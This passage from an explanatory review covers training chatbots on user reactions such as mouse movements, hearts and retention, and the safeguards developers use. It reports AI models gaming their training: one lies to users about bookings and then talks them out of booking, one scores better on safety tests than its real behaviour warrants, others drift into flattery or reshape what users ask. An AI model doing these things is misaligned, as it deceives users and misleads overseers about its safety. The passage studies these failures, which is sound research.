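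More accurate reward models did not always lead to better training results. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1 mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Training with the text-only reward model raised the scores by 0.12 points, and training with the most accurate one, which used mouse and gaze data, raised them by 0.19. The largest improvement, 0.35 points, came from the reward model that used mouse data without gaze data, although its accuracy was slightly lower at 63%. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model with both had fitted noise in the webcam data.

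Mouse tracking works best for long answers, where people have to scroll. It costs nothing to record, but it exists only for answers somebody has read, so each round of training needs new readers. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results may encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

### The case for user signals, and the safeguards

The argument for training on user reactions is partly about cost. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users vote on replies, while everybody leaves some trace of a reaction. Han and colleagues make a stronger argument, that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. When a stranger asks for comfort or a joke, a labeler can judge the reply only by imagining being that person.

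Live tests partly support training on user reactions. Companies have repeatedly raised the metrics they targeted. But the Ψ-learning bot of 2020 also drew warmer reactions than its pretrained version, and people still rated it lower. A company that measures only hearts or time in the app would miss such a drop in ratings. Retention is a more independent check, and Chai's chatbot passed it, though people also return to things that are bad for them.

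Developers have mostly responded by giving user signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It kept two, whether the user continues within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up, and used them only to select examples for supervised training. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

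Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, shows that annotators' preferences can be overfitted too. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. Engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and emoji use rose sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Over all 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, the same drift towards cheerfulness as in 2019. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a sentiment score alone cannot show how much of the increase users needed.

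Filtering helps somewhat. When Pang and colleagues left out replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead of the 20-word signal grew from 12 points to 16. Williams and colleagues had less success using a language model to discard harmful conversations before training. This reduced harm in several settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, which the filter had more trouble recognising. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

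Developers can also make the reward for user approval conditional. Han and colleagues suggest counting a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that the model gets no reward for saying goodbye mid-conversation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary preference training while being no more sycophantic than the base model. Both methods require developers to know in advance which fault to guard against, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released a sycophantic model.

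OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which would address flattery that people enjoy today and regret next week. This is difficult because a user's decision to come back next month depends on hundreds of replies and many other factors, and Han and colleagues found retention harder to predict than heart reactions. Rewarding a model for what a user does weeks later also gives it an incentive to change the user. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves, but their own attempts with up to ten steps were too unstable to test this.

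Delayed measures also give users time to adapt. Suppose a chatbot handles 90% of casual messages well and 50% of programming questions, and people send equal numbers of each. Its success rate is 70%. If users learn to bring it fewer programming questions, until these make up a fifth of the total, the rate rises to 82% although no reply has improved. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes this as another route to reward exploitation, in which a model scores better by changing what people ask. The effect can also hide real progress, because people who stopped asking the old model about programming won't discover in a one-week test that the new one is good at it.
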